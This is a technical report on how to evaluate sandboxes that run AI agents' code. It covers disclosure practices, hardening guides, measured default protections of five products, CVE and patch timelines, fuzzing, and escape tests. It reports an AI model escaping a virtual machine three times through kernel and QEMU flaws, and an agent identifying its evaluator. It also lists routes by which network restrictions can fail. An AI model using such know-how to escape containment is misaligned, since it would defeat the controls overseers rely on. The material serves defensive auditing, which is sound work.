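| Mentions of gVisor in the kernel's log | gVisor handles the system calls. |
| A hardware name of "Google Compute Engine" | The container runs in a virtual machine in Google's cloud. |
| Web connections worked through a proxy that required a login, while the other kinds tried failed | The operator blocks all other routes out. |
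| A first process with the name process_api | This program supervises the others and enforces resource limits. |
| No visible system-call filter | gVisor does the filtering instead. |

The inference that gVisor was present is strong. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's own tests, gVisor reported a kernel version with "gvisor" in its name, while Daytona's container reported the same kernel as the host. But developers can choose what a sandbox's kernel reports, and the Linux version that gVisor gives is invented, so an operator who wanted to mislead customers could change such names.

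The other inferences are weaker. cw00h drew the virtual machine as the outermost layer and process_api as the innermost, but the clues are better evidence that the parts exist than of how they fit together. cw00h acknowledged guessing at the supervisor's role. cw00h also concluded that a realistic escape would probably need a flaw in gVisor or process_api. If the diagram is right, however, process_api runs inside gVisor and gVisor runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who exploited either flaw would still be inside the virtual machine.

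A tester working inside a sandbox can check statements about its architecture, mounts and network path. The tester can learn little about which other customers share the machine, how recently the operator updated the host, or what happens to files after a session. One session is also not enough to establish that all the others have the same settings.

### The dispute over secrecy

Some vendors may object that publishing such details helps attackers. An attacker can use a version number to identify known flaws to try before the vendor installs the fix, and a list of permitted system calls to decide where to concentrate. An architecture diagram may reveal the weakest component. Without these documents, an attacker has to probe the system, which takes time and may trigger an alarm. Even if secrecy can't make a weak sandbox strong, a delay of a few weeks could be worth having if the vendor used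 it to find and fix the flaw first.

The usual argument for publishing a sandbox's design is that a system's protection should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle, called open design, in 1975. An exposed architecture is much harder to replace than a leaked password, which a company can change in minutes. BoxLite's developers follow the principle by assuming an attacker who knows the software's internals. Publication also lets honest researchers find mistakes and customers check what they buy.

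Details of a code sandbox are especially hard to keep secret because every customer can run programs inside it. cw00h took about a day to identify the likely engine, the cloud provider and the network restrictions of a new product. The agent that AISI asked to study its surroundings identified the institute. Attackers can also read the source code of gVisor and Firecracker, regardless of what a vendor publishes about its product.

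There is therefore a strong case for publishing details of architecture, mounts, network rules and sandbox reuse, because customers need to know them and attackers can often discover them anyway. The case is weaker for internal addresses, alarm thresholds and a list of hosts still awaiting an update, which help attackers more than they help customers choose a product. Version numbers are harder to decide because they are useful to both. A vendor could publish the latest version it has finished installing on every host and its maximum delay for security fixes, without revealing which hosts are behind during an update.

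A vendor can also show the sensitive details to outside assessors who agree to keep them confidential and publish only their conclusions. This is better than asking customers to trust the vendor alone, but customers must also trust the assessors' skill and independence. Far fewer people see the evidence than if it were public, and the assessors may see it only once. For their conclusions to be useful, the assessors should state which version they examined and when, which checklist items they saw, and whether the vendor could change the published text.

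### Why documents show intention

Even complete and honest documents describe what the developers meant to build, which may differ from what the code does. In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's jailer, the "second line of defense" behind the microVM, that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Comparing the design with the checklist would have given an outsider no reason to suspect this flaw.

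Documents also go out of date. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that the jailer's filter allowed 24 system calls. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined Firecracker in E2B's self-hosted product in 2026, its filter allowed 55. Agache and colleagues also wrote that Firecracker did not emulate PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. Later versions do, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5747* describes a flaw in that code that could crash Firecracker and, under certain conditions, let an attacker run code on the host.

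Firecracker's developers include the system call filter rules with each release, so an outsider can read the policy for an exact version. But debug builds have no default filter, and an operator can replace the filter or switch it off at startup. The developers warn against switching it off in production, but readers cannot tell from the documents whether a particular vendor has followed the warning.

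Checks of the running system can also be wrong. In Arrakis, a product that uses the Cloud Hypervisor engine, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no filter on the main thread but one on each of the other 32 threads. A tester who looked only at the main thread would have wrongly concluded that Arrakis had no filter.

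## Hardening guidance and the configuration that actually runs

Operators harden a sandbox by changing settings or adding restrictions that leave an attacker fewer options. Engine developers and standards bodies publish guides to doing this. A usable guide lists each setting with the threat it addresses, its drawbacks and a test that it works. Operators need to know the threat to judge whether the setting matters to them, and they need the test because editing a configuration file doesn't guarantee that the setting works.

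The CIS Docker Benchmark, a list of recommended Docker settings from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), has an entry on process limits that comes close to this standard. Tenable's *5.29 Ensure that the PIDs cgroup limit is used* reproduces the setting, a flag that caps the number of processes in a container, with 100 as an example. The cap protects against a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until the whole machine stops responding. Datadog's *Container runtime should include the --pids-limit flag for cgroup limit parameter* adds a step to read back the container's limit and check that it isn't 0 or −1, which both mean "no limit". With a limit of 100, a large software build may fail if it needs more processes than that at once.

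This check shows that Docker has stored a process limit. A stronger check would start a container with a limit of 100 processes, run a harmless program that tries to start 200, and confirm that the kernel blocks the excess.

### Four guides

CIS (2024) gives most of these details throughout version 1.7 of its benchmark. An entry normally includes a rationale, the impact of the change, audit steps, a fix and the default value. CIS labels an entry "automated" if software can fully decide whether a system passes, and "manual" if a person has to do part of the check. All 32 entries on running containers are manual, so a clean automated scan can't establish that a system passes the section that matters most for a sandbox. None of the 32 titles concerns which outside addresses a container may contact.

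CIS (2025) announced version 1.8 of its Docker benchmark in August 2025, with 27 updates and support for Docker 28. CIS's *Docker* page offers this version for download. By May 2026, Daytona's default installation used Docker 29. Entry numbers also change between benchmark versions. Datadog lists the process limit as 5.28, but in version 1.7 entry 5.28 is about using the latest image. An audit report should therefore give the benchmark's version as well as the entry number.

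Customers should also check which part of the benchmark a "CIS-compliant" label covers. According to Docker's *CIS Benchmark*, the company's hardened images meet the section on images, except for one entry about a feature Docker has retired. The operator remains responsible for the host, the Docker daemon and the settings of running containers. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise CIS-compliant images while running them with most protections turned off.

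Firecracker's host guide, *Production Host Setup Recommendations*, is closer to the needs of a company that runs code for strangers. It strongly advises operators with several customers to turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core and can open a side channel between them. The guide gives the start-up setting and a command that reads the result from the running kernel. With multithreading off, a busy host gets less work done. Firecracker's developers also recommend running each microVM through the jailer, under a dedicated, unprivileged user account.

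Operators who follow a hardening guide exactly may still lack a protection it is supposed to enable. A Firecracker changelog records a fix for a processor protection that the host guide's instructions had failed to enable on ARM machines. Checking the running host could have revealed the gap, but following the guide's steps would not have. The same release deprecated a command-line option that Firecracker's guide had included for choosing the strictest system-call filter.

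gVisor's *Production guide* is a poor fit for AI sandboxes, despite its title. It lists untrusted code among gVisor's uses and then adds that "This guide is not appropriate for this use-case". It is for operators who want to put gVisor around software they already trust, so much of its advice concerns speed. For example, it suggests that a "semi-trusted" application could use the faster but less secure network mode if network performance is paramount, which would be bad advice for hostile code. gVisor's *Performance Guide* is helpful on when sandboxing is worth its cost: a trusted database may gain little, because an attacker who breaks into it already has the users' data.

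The fourth guide, from the American standards institute NIST, is *Application Container Security Guide*, or SP 800-190 (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017). It covers containers and their surroundings. Aqua Security's *Full-Stack Container Protection* summarises some of the risks: passwords left inside images, out-of-date images in the stores that distribute them, and administrators with unlimited access to the systems that start containers. Chainguard reported that NIST had no plans to update the guide. Eight years after publication, two of its three authors discussed it in a podcast from EM360Tech, which described its recommendations as still "central to container security". A team can use the guide to check for components it has forgotten, but the guide predates the public release of gVisor and Firecracker, so it doesn't contain exact settings for them.

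Products need hardening guides too. Tako VM is a small product that runs untrusted code in Docker containers. Its *Hardening Guide* describes the "production configuration" that turns on its defences, along with the trade-offs. Customers who skip such a guide may have fewer defences than the product's description suggests.

### The main layers

A system-call filter limits the requests a process can make to the kernel, even after an attacker takes it over. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a data-analysis script 100 times in microsandbox, a microVM product, and its host process made 25 different system calls. The process had no filter, so an attacker who controlled it could have tried any other call the kernel offers. Firecracker made 13 different calls in the same test, and its filter allowed 55.

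Linux divides the administrator's powers into about 40 privileges, such as changing network settings or ignoring file permissions. A process can drop the ones it doesn't need. A related setting stops it from gaining privileges later by starting a program that would grant them.

Normally, a file's owner decides who may read it, and the administrator can read everything. Mandatory access control, commonly provided on Linux by AppArmor or SELinux, adds a central policy that the kernel enforces even against the administrator's processes. With user separation, code can appear to be the administrator inside the sandbox while the host treats it as an ordinary user, so it has few powers if it escapes.

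Process limits contain fork bombs. Outbound network controls restrict which outside addresses the code can contact, which protects data the code is allowed to read.

These layers restrict the untrusted code directly in a container, but in a microVM product they usually restrict the host program that runs the microVM, as the jailer does for Firecracker. gVisor's engine needs several of them for its basic isolation. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, the engine runs with as few privileges as possible and the strictest system-call filter that still lets it work.

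### Five products with default settings

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured which of these protections customers get without changing any settings. They installed five products on one rented server, using the default settings and single-tenant threat model described earlier. The study also covers vulnerability records, patching and fuzzing, which need different methods.

| Product and engine | Sensitive kernel features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (28 probes) | Hardening layers on by default (of 7) | Layers the operator can't add |
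|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Daytona (runc) | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers chose the 14 kernel features because attackers could use each in a known type of attack. "Reachable" means that the kernel passed a request to the relevant code. It doesn't mean that the code has a flaw or that an attack would work, and they tried no attacks.

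The counts of reachable kernel features are also hard to compare across engine classes. Daytona's count covers features of the host kernel, whereas a microVM's count usually covers features of the untrusted inner kernel. Arrakis's count of 12 is therefore not evidence that its host is more exposed than Daytona's. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute E2B's count of 7 to Firecracker's system-call filter, but that filter restricts the Firecracker process on the host. The configuration of E2B's inner kernel and its restrictions on ordinary users seem a more likely explanation.

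One of Arrakis's 12 features does concern the host. Code in the sandbox can open the device that programs use to create virtual machines, and three harmless queries to it returned real answers. The researchers deliberately did not try to create a virtual machine. If creating one works, untrusted code can send requests to a complicated part of the host's kernel that it could not otherwise reach.

The leak probes checked for information that identifies the host. Arrakis revealed the processor's model name. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and a product name from its firmware. Daytona revealed ten details, including the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would let code recognise the machine if it ran there again. These leaks can help an attacker choose a method or work out who runs the machine, but they don't provide a way out of the sandbox. Daytona's total would have been nine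 in an earlier run, because a leftover disk connection on the host changed one result.

The figures for hardening layers need the most careful reading. The seven layers are system-call filters, AppArmor, SELinux, user separation, dropped privileges, a setting that blocks new privileges, and process limits. The server used AppArmor, which normally rules out SELinux, so the researchers skipped SELinux for every product and tested only six layers. They also decline to rank products by the number of active layers. gVisor depends on its four layers to contain its own engine, while E2B's two back up a virtual machine, so having twice as many layers doesn't make gVisor twice as well protected.

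The number of layers that an operator can't add is easier to compare. Daytona's is high, at five. Four are ruled out because its source code starts every container as "privileged", a Docker mode that gives a container nearly all the host's powers: the system-call filter, AppArmor, user separation and the switch against new privileges. CIS has an entry against privileged containers, but a Daytona operator can't comply with it without editing the product's code. The fifth is a process limit, which Daytona has no option for, though the researchers estimate that adding one would take about two lines of code. Daytona's engine, runc, supports all seven layers, so these gaps come from the product built on it.

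For the other products, the researchers mostly inferred from source code and documentation that an operator could add a missing layer. They tried none of these 16 cases, and some may fail in practice. For example, virtual machines need access to the processor's virtualisation features, which user separation may remove.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov planned to notify Arrakis's maintainers before publication and include their response in the paper. The paper contains none, so it is unclear whether Arrakis exposed the virtualisation device on purpose. The two researchers saw no need to keep the Daytona finding secret, since anyone can read the setting in its public code. The measurements date from May 2026, and customers can check the current code to see whether Daytona still starts its containers in privileged mode.

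### How an audit can go wrong

In earlier runs, the researchers recorded Arrakis as having no filter because they read only its main thread. The other 32 threads had filters. Cloud Hypervisor's main thread reads its options at startup and launches workers to imitate disks and network cards. Each worker gets a filter, and the workers are the threads that handle data from untrusted code. Linux can apply a different filter to each thread, so an audit has to examine all of them.

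This mistake made Arrakis look worse than it was. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The same check would pass a sandbox whose main thread had a filter, even if one worker lacked it.

An audit can also check privileges at the wrong moment. Daytona's only default layer is dropped privileges, which the researchers observed in the process that sets up the container. They warn that privileged mode would give privileges back to the untrusted program that runs afterwards.

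Even an accurate reading of the configuration may not show that a layer is useful. gVisor passed the process-limit check with a cap of 76,946 because the study accepts any finite number. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could see that Arrakis's workers had filters but couldn't read the rules, so they don't know how much the filters block. The surest way to test a layer is to try something it should forbid. They left such tests for later work, along with all measurement of outbound network controls.

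### Checking a "no outbound network" setting

Suppose an operator runs an agent's code in sandboxes whose "no outbound network" setting shows as on. To test whether anything enforces it, the operator rents a server outside its own network and records all traffic that reaches it. The server also answers DNS lookups for a domain name the operator bought for the test.

The operator starts with the setting off and connects to the server from a sandbox. The connection must succeed and appear in the server's records. Otherwise, a failure in the real test might mean only that the server was down or that the sandbox lacked the software needed to connect.

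The operator then switches the setting on, starts a new sandbox in the same way a customer's would start, and makes these attempts:

| Attempt | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Connect to the server by its name, then by its numerical address | The product blocks name lookups but not connections. |
| Repeat over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system | The rules cover only the older system, IPv4. |
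| Send a message that needs no reply | The rules cover only ordinary two-way connections. |
| Look up a new name in the test domain | A name service on the host passes requests to the outside. |
| Contact test services on the host, on the private network and in another sandbox | The rules block the internet but not internal systems. |
| Try again immediately after start-up, and after pausing and resuming the sandbox | The rules take effect late or disappear. |

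Each attempt must fail inside the sandbox, and the server's records must stay empty. The operator needs to check both because a program can report an error after its message has already left. The name lookup matters because the name itself can carry data. For example, a lookup for "password123" in the test domain would send that word to whoever runs the domain. For internal systems, the operator checks the test services' records instead.

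Next, the operator disables the firewall rule on a test machine and repeats the attempts. If they still appear to fail, the test can't detect a missing rule, so its earlier result doesn't show that the rule works. The operator should also stop the program that applies the rules and try to start a sandbox. The sandbox should either fail to start or start without a network connection. If it starts with normal internet access, the product would lose its protection whenever that program crashed.

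A sandbox with no network device is easier to check than one whose device is restricted by a list of rules, because there are fewer rules to get wrong. But many agents need a relay to a language model, as AISI's did. That relay is a permitted route out of the sandbox, so the operator has to test what else it will forward.

The operator should repeat these tests after every update and on randomly chosen hosts, because network controls have failed in both products and laboratories.

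### What hardening costs in compatibility

Blocking the network is often the first measure to break something, because software builds download packages. Engines that block or replace kernel features cause subtler failures. gVisor's developers say their design comes "at the price of reduced application compatibility and higher per-system call overhead". Leaving out kernel features reduces compatibility but also provides some of the protection. gVisor reached only five of the 14 sensitive features partly because it doesn't offer some of them, including a fast method of reading and writing data. Programs that require that method will fail.

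Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent have measured this drawback. Tencent trains AI agents on programming tasks and runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 74,379 test cases from ten datasets in both gVisor and ordinary runc containers.

| Environment | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| runc | 86.78% |
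| gVisor before fixes | 85.18% |
| gVisor after fixes | 86.91% |

Before the fixes, gVisor passed about 1,200 fewer cases than runc. The failures clustered in a few software projects, so a single change could fix hundreds of cases. One project failed because gVisor lacked a system call for copying part of a file, which it now has. Another error kept a terminal program looping needlessly, using 96.6% of a processor core in every agent's container. Correcting gVisor's response to one system call reduced that processor use to zero.

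About 13% of cases also failed under runc, and without that comparison an engineer might have blamed gVisor for all the failures. One test failed about a third of the time in any environment, depending on the order in which the tests ran. A build of an Android email program often failed in gVisor because two steps interfered with each other, but it also failed in five of seven runs under runc. gVisor's slower system calls made the interference more likely but did not cause it. gVisor's small lead after the fixes is probably due to chance failures of this kind.

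The overall average combines workloads with different results. In a set of 89 command-line tasks, runc passed all 89, while gVisor passed 84 before the fixes and 87 after. The fixes targeted problems that these datasets exposed, so a company with different software should expect a result between the "before" and "after" figures, or worse if it depends on unusual kernel features. The pass rates don't measure speed, and gVisor's production guide warns that programs that read and write many files, such as databases, slow down the most.

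Some failures came from restrictions on outside network access and could be fixed without changing gVisor's code. For Maven, a tool that builds Java programs, Tan and colleagues recommend downloading the necessary packages into a local store beforehand. The operator can then keep outbound access closed during the build. Opening the network to fix a failed download removes that protection for every program in the sandbox.

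## Records of vulnerabilities, patches and fuzzing

Public records show which flaws people have found in a sandbox's engine, when the engine's developers fixed them, when each product adopted the fix, and whether anyone is systematically looking for more. This history supplements the sandbox's settings, which show its current protections. Andronchik and Lokhmakov gathered these records for the five products whose default settings they measured.

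### How a flaw becomes a CVE

A CVE usually starts with a private report to the developers, who confirm the flaw and write a fix. An organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers reserves one and later publishes a record. The record describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and usually gives a severity score out of 10. Other databases, such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), copy the record and may add their own analysis.

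A flaw can be fixed weeks before it is recorded in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) records that GitHub reserved a CVE number on 13 May 2026 for a serious flaw in Cloud Hypervisor, the engine in Arrakis. The developers released fixed versions the next day, but NVD's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) gives 9 June as the date it received the record. Intruder's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) lists NVD's status for the flaw as "Deferred", and GitHub assigned the severity score of 8.9.

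The delay was longer for Kata Containers, an engine that runs containers inside small virtual machines. Bombo (2026), in *CVE-2026-47243*, announced on 21 May that a new release fixed an escape flaw, which let code with full control of a virtual machine take full control of the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.2, and gives the record's publication date as 7 August. A customer who checked only the catalogue would have missed the flaw for 11 weeks. GCVE (2026) lists another Kata escape, through a feature that is on by default. GitHub reserved that flaw's number on 5 May and published the record on 23 July. Both flaws involved a helper program that shares host folders with the virtual machine, a kind of sharing that Firecracker's designers chose to avoid.

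An engine's developers also influence its CVE count. Amazon assigns CVE numbers for Firecracker, and Google assigns them for gVisor. Under gVisor's policy, a flaw that stays inside the sandbox's outer boundary normally gets no CVE. Some fixes never get a number. Firecracker's release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github firecracker-microvm/firecracker v1.14.4*, include a fix, with no CVE listed, for a bug that could leave a microVM with access to memory that Firecracker considered freed.

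### Two ways to announce a fix

In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the developers keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, then publish the fix and the details together. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor work this way. In November 2025, Aleksa Sarai of the Linux company SUSE revealed three flaws in runc that could let code escape a container. Fixes were available, and SecurityWeek reported that some affected vendors had known about the flaws in advance.

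gVisor's developers have tended to fix first and announce later. The fix goes out in an ordinary release, and the CVE follows months afterwards. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced gVisor's four most recent CVEs and found that the fixed releases came out 165, 370, 445 and 458 days before the flaws became public. One of the four let unprivileged users reach restricted files. Its fix shipped on 23 March 2024, and OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) dates the CVE to 28 March 2025.

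Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider this strictly better for operators than coordinated disclosure, because anyone on the latest release is safe before attackers can read about the flaw. But that only helps operators who update routinely. gVisor's source code is public, so an attacker who studies each change may recognise a security fix long before the announcement. During that time, operators on older releases don't know that the update matters, whereas coordinated disclosure would warn them at the same time as attackers.

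Both habits make it hard to measure how fast developers fix flaws. For runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the median time from disclosure to fix is zero days because the developers don't disclose a flaw until the fix is ready, however long it took. To judge their speed, a customer would need to know when the developers first heard of the flaw, and these figures don't include that date.

### Counts for five engines

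Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the CVEs from the 24 months to 20 May 2026.

| Engine | CVEs | Escape-class | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Two leaks of host information and one breach inside the sandbox |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | One leak of host information |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not sorted | Not sorted |

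"Escape-class" includes flaws that could be one step in an escape, even if nobody has demonstrated the remaining steps. Both of Firecracker's escape-class flaws depend on further conditions. Lutra Security's *Arbitrary Host File Overwrite via Symlink in Firecracker Jailer* (2026) describes the attacker in the January 2026 jailer flaw as a user on the host who can already write to the jailer's folders. Code in a microVM has no such access unless it has already escaped. The April flaw fits the label better because the attack starts inside the microVM, but it affects only operators who have turned on Firecracker's optional PCI support. AWS says that running code on the host also takes further preconditions, such as a custom guest kernel. Operators who left PCI support off and restricted access to the jailer's folders were exposed to neither flaw.

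Severity scores can be just as uncertain. GitHub's database rates Cloud Hypervisor's other CVE 7.2 ("high"), while the official CVE record rates it 9.1 ("critical"). The two assessments differ only on whether the attacker needs local access or can attack over a network.

The three runc flaws of November 2025 involve the way runc sets up a container's files. At least three earlier CVEs involve the same kind of mistake, so it is reasonable to expect more. Over runc's whole history, 13 of 16 CVEs are container escapes. AWS responded to the November flaws by stating in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary".

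The kernel's total is hundreds of times larger than any engine's, and its counts for past months keep growing. The count for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks as NVD added records. Most of these flaws have little bearing on a given sandbox. Kernel flaws matter most for containers, which share the host's kernel.

A kernel flaw called Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April 2026, lets an ordinary process gain an administrator's powers. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026), published the next day, explained how the flaw had affected the company's infrastructure. The same day, E2B wrote on its *Insights* page that its sandboxes were not affected. This is the vendor's own claim, but it is plausible because Firecracker's design already treats the inner kernel as untrusted. By 13 May, AWS (2026) was tracking a family of related kernel flaws in a running bulletin, with a patching timeline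 for each affected service.

### Why zero can mean that nobody looked

Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave libkrun out of their ranking rather than put it first, because its zero in the table has three possible explanations. The code might have no flaws, though that is unlikely for a program of about 72,000 lines. The developers might have fixed flaws without requesting CVEs. The third explanation, which the researchers think most likely, is that nobody has searched hard. They found no published study of libkrun's security and no public fuzzing. A search of its code for "fuzz" produced five matches, all names of variables for graphical input.

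libkrun is nearly as large as Firecracker, which has about 85,000 lines, but it has attracted far less attention. It has about 2,100 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they want to follow, against Firecracker's 34,200. Stars measure popularity, which is only a rough guide to how many people have looked for flaws.

The researchers overstate the evidence when they call libkrun's position the "riskiest posture in the set" for undiscovered flaws. The records would be the same if libkrun were very secure and nobody had checked. The evidence supports only their description elsewhere of the risk as "unmeasured".

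A count of zero flaws can also result from searching the wrong database. The researchers searched OSV, a large public database of flaws in open-source software, for five engines by name and found nothing for four of them. Three of those four had CVEs in other databases.

A rising CVE count may also mean that people have started looking for flaws. Firecracker had no CVEs in the first 20 months of the period, then two within 11 weeks. An independent researcher helped AWS with one, and AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting the other. The jailer flaw affected version 1.13.1 and all earlier versions, so Firecracker was vulnerable throughout the 20 months without a CVE.

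Better tools have the same effect. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite KernelGPT, which used GPT-4 to describe more of the Linux kernel's system calls to a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. KernelGPT found 24 previously unknown bugs that predated the tool, and led to 11 CVEs.

### How long products wait for fixes

Many products pin their engine to an exact version and keep using that version, even after the engine's developers release a fix, until somebody changes it. The table shows the situation in May 2026.

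| Product | Engine version in use | Fixes missing for known CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Latest release | None |
| Daytona, default installation | runc 1.3.5 | None |
| microsandbox | libkrun, updated every one to three months | Unknown, as libkrun has no CVEs |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 | Two |
| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker 1.14.1, with E2B's changes | One, relevant only with PCI on |
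| E2B, hosted | Not public | Unknown |

Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while the engine's developers published 12 newer releases. One line in an installation script sets the version, and nothing updates it automatically. Arrakis had gone at least 90 days without the fix for the information leak and seven days without the fix for the escape flaw. A week's delay is not unusual, but three months is long for a flaw with a published fix and a "critical" score. Daytona's patches were current, although it has a weaker class of engine than Arrakis.

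Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that E2B's self-hosted default had not changed for 399 days, since 17 April 2025. That date is very probably wrong. The default is a build of Firecracker 1.14.1, which AWS named in January 2026 as one of the releases that fixed the jailer flaw. Ecosyste.ms' *fc-versions* (2025) also shows that E2B created its repository for such builds on 7 December 2025. If the year should be 2026, the default had gone unchanged for 34 days.

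Firecracker's developers fixed the PCI flaw on 7 April 2026, but 44 days later E2B's default build still lacked the fix. This exposed customers only if E2B's software starts Firecracker with PCI on. The build should have the jailer fix because E2B based it on Firecracker 1.14.1, but the researchers could not confirm this. E2B made two newer builds in May 2026. The recorded change in one of them repairs the saving and restoring of sandboxes, so a recent build date does not show that E2B added a security fix.

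E2B's public code does not reliably show which Firecracker version its hosted service runs. According to E2B's *fc-versions*, the company releases a new Firecracker build to some users, then to all of them, and updates the public default only once the build has proved stable. Hosted customers may therefore get a fix before self-hosting ones, and two hosted customers may have different versions on the same day. Entries from 14 July to 3 August in E2B's *Changelog* (2026) mention "dependency and base image CVE patches" but give no Firecracker version.

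Daytona's instructions tell operators to install Docker from Docker's own site, and that package includes a fixed runc. An operator who uses Ubuntu's package archive instead gets a vulnerable version, because Ubuntu's maintainers declined to add the fixes for the three November flaws there, calling the changes "too intrusive". An earlier version of the analysis assumed that operators used Ubuntu's archive, so Daytona appeared permanently vulnerable until the researchers checked how customers install it. A vendor's statement about patches should therefore specify the installation method. Daytona's operators must also update the host's kernel themselves, because Docker's package does not include it.

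Installing updates promptly also leaves some flaws unpatched. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how the AI model GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a developer's computer. The first escape relied on recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. The developer then installed every available update, and the model used flaws that were public but whose fixes had not reached the system's packages, or that nobody had classed as security bugs. Finally, the developer rebuilt QEMU and its supporting software from the latest source code, and the model found several previously unknown flaws. This was only one machine, and its engine is not among the five in the comparison. Still, checking every CVE against every installed package would have stopped only the first escape.

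### Fuzzing in public

Fuzzing can find flaws before they appear in any record. To test a component, developers write a fuzz target, a short program that passes generated inputs to that component. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for public evidence that each engine's developers had written fuzz targets and that somebody was running them.

| Engine | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|
| gVisor | Continuous, with results on a public dashboard |
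| Linux kernel | Continuous, with results on a public dashboard |
| runc | Two targets for a small part of the code, set up for Google's OSS-Fuzz service |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 18 targets, which the project compiles but does not run |
| Firecracker | None, though a build option makes it easier for others to fuzz |
| libkrun | None |

gVisor's developers also run a short fuzzing test before each release and have written a separate tool for fuzzing system-call filters. Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University built another fuzzer, G-Fuzz, specifically for gVisor. It reached chosen parts of the code up to 131 times faster than the standard tool. None of the three microVM engines has continuous public fuzzing, so a customer who wants both a microVM and public evidence of this kind can't have them from this group.

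The researchers' earlier notes said that Firecracker's developers fuzzed it publicly and that fuzzing had found about 60% of its CVEs. When the researchers checked, they found no fuzz targets or OSS-Fuzz set-up. Firecracker has a build option that replaces some random values with fixed ones so that a fuzzer's results are repeatable. Two automated tests confirm that the option compiles in a test build and that a release build rejects it, but neither runs a fuzzer.

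The researchers also looked at how the five CVEs in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor were discovered, and found no sign that a fuzzer had caught any of them. gVisor's fuzzing may still be useful, because its developers may fix what the fuzzer finds without requesting a CVE. In that case, the CVE list would consist mostly of flaws the fuzzer had missed. Fix notes also often leave out who or what found a flaw, so a fuzzer may have found some of the five.

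Cloud Hypervisor's escape flaw illustrates the difference between having a fuzz target and using it. Under certain conditions, the code that imitates a disk released memory that the host's kernel was still using. According to the project's notice, an attacker could turn this error into a full escape. One of the project's 18 fuzz targets covers the disk code, but the automated checks on each proposed change only confirm that the targets compile and don't run them.

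Demi Marie of Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolation, found the flaw in a manual audit, and an engineer at Meta wrote the fix. The flaw had been present from version 21.0 until version 51.2. Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest that running the existing target might have found it sooner, and they propose a nightly run as a low-effort first step. This is uncertain because the error occurred only if the kernel finished two disk operations in a particular order, which generated inputs alone may not bring about. Targets that nobody runs also produce no data for a Good–Turing estimate.

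The fuzzing evidence above covers only what is public. Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker internally, and Google and Meta probably fuzz gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor more than they publish. "None" in the table therefore means no public evidence, and Firecracker may well have been fuzzed more than runc. A large customer could ask Amazon which components and versions it fuzzes, for how many processor hours, and how many of the failures it found remain unfixed.

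## Controlled tests with probe suites and AI agents

Fuzzing usually tests one component at a time. Testers can also run hostile code in a complete sandbox, or put an AI agent inside and tell it to break out. Such tests can show whether a restriction holds, whether an attacker can use a weakness the testers planted, or whether an attacker can find a weakness nobody knew about. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a sandbox that blocks every forbidden network connection may still have an undiscovered flaw in its engine, and an agent's escape through a planted weakness doesn't show that any real product has that weakness.

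Researchers have published few tests of this kind. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey of work on AI coding agents, six present benchmarks for escapes and other attacks. Some of these don't test a sandbox. RedCode, for example, has more than 4,000 test cases that measure whether an agent will run or write risky code.

### Testing restrictions one at a time

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 Python tests that each try one thing untrusted code might do. They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources. Its network rules block all traffic except to a few internal addresses that the platform needs.

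| What the tests try to do | Tests | Recorded result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system, its folders and its files | 19 | Mostly allowed, but other users, other processes and hardware sensors were hidden |
| Change files, folders and permissions | 17 | Write access in only two top-level folders |
| Contact outside services | 8 | All denied |
| Use up resources, damage the system or gain an administrator's powers | 7 | All denied |

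The most useful finding was that untrusted code could read environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. Some contained keys and internal addresses. The team then reviewed whether the code needed access to the variables. A customer could have read an accurate description of Dyff's gVisor and network settings without learning of this exposure.

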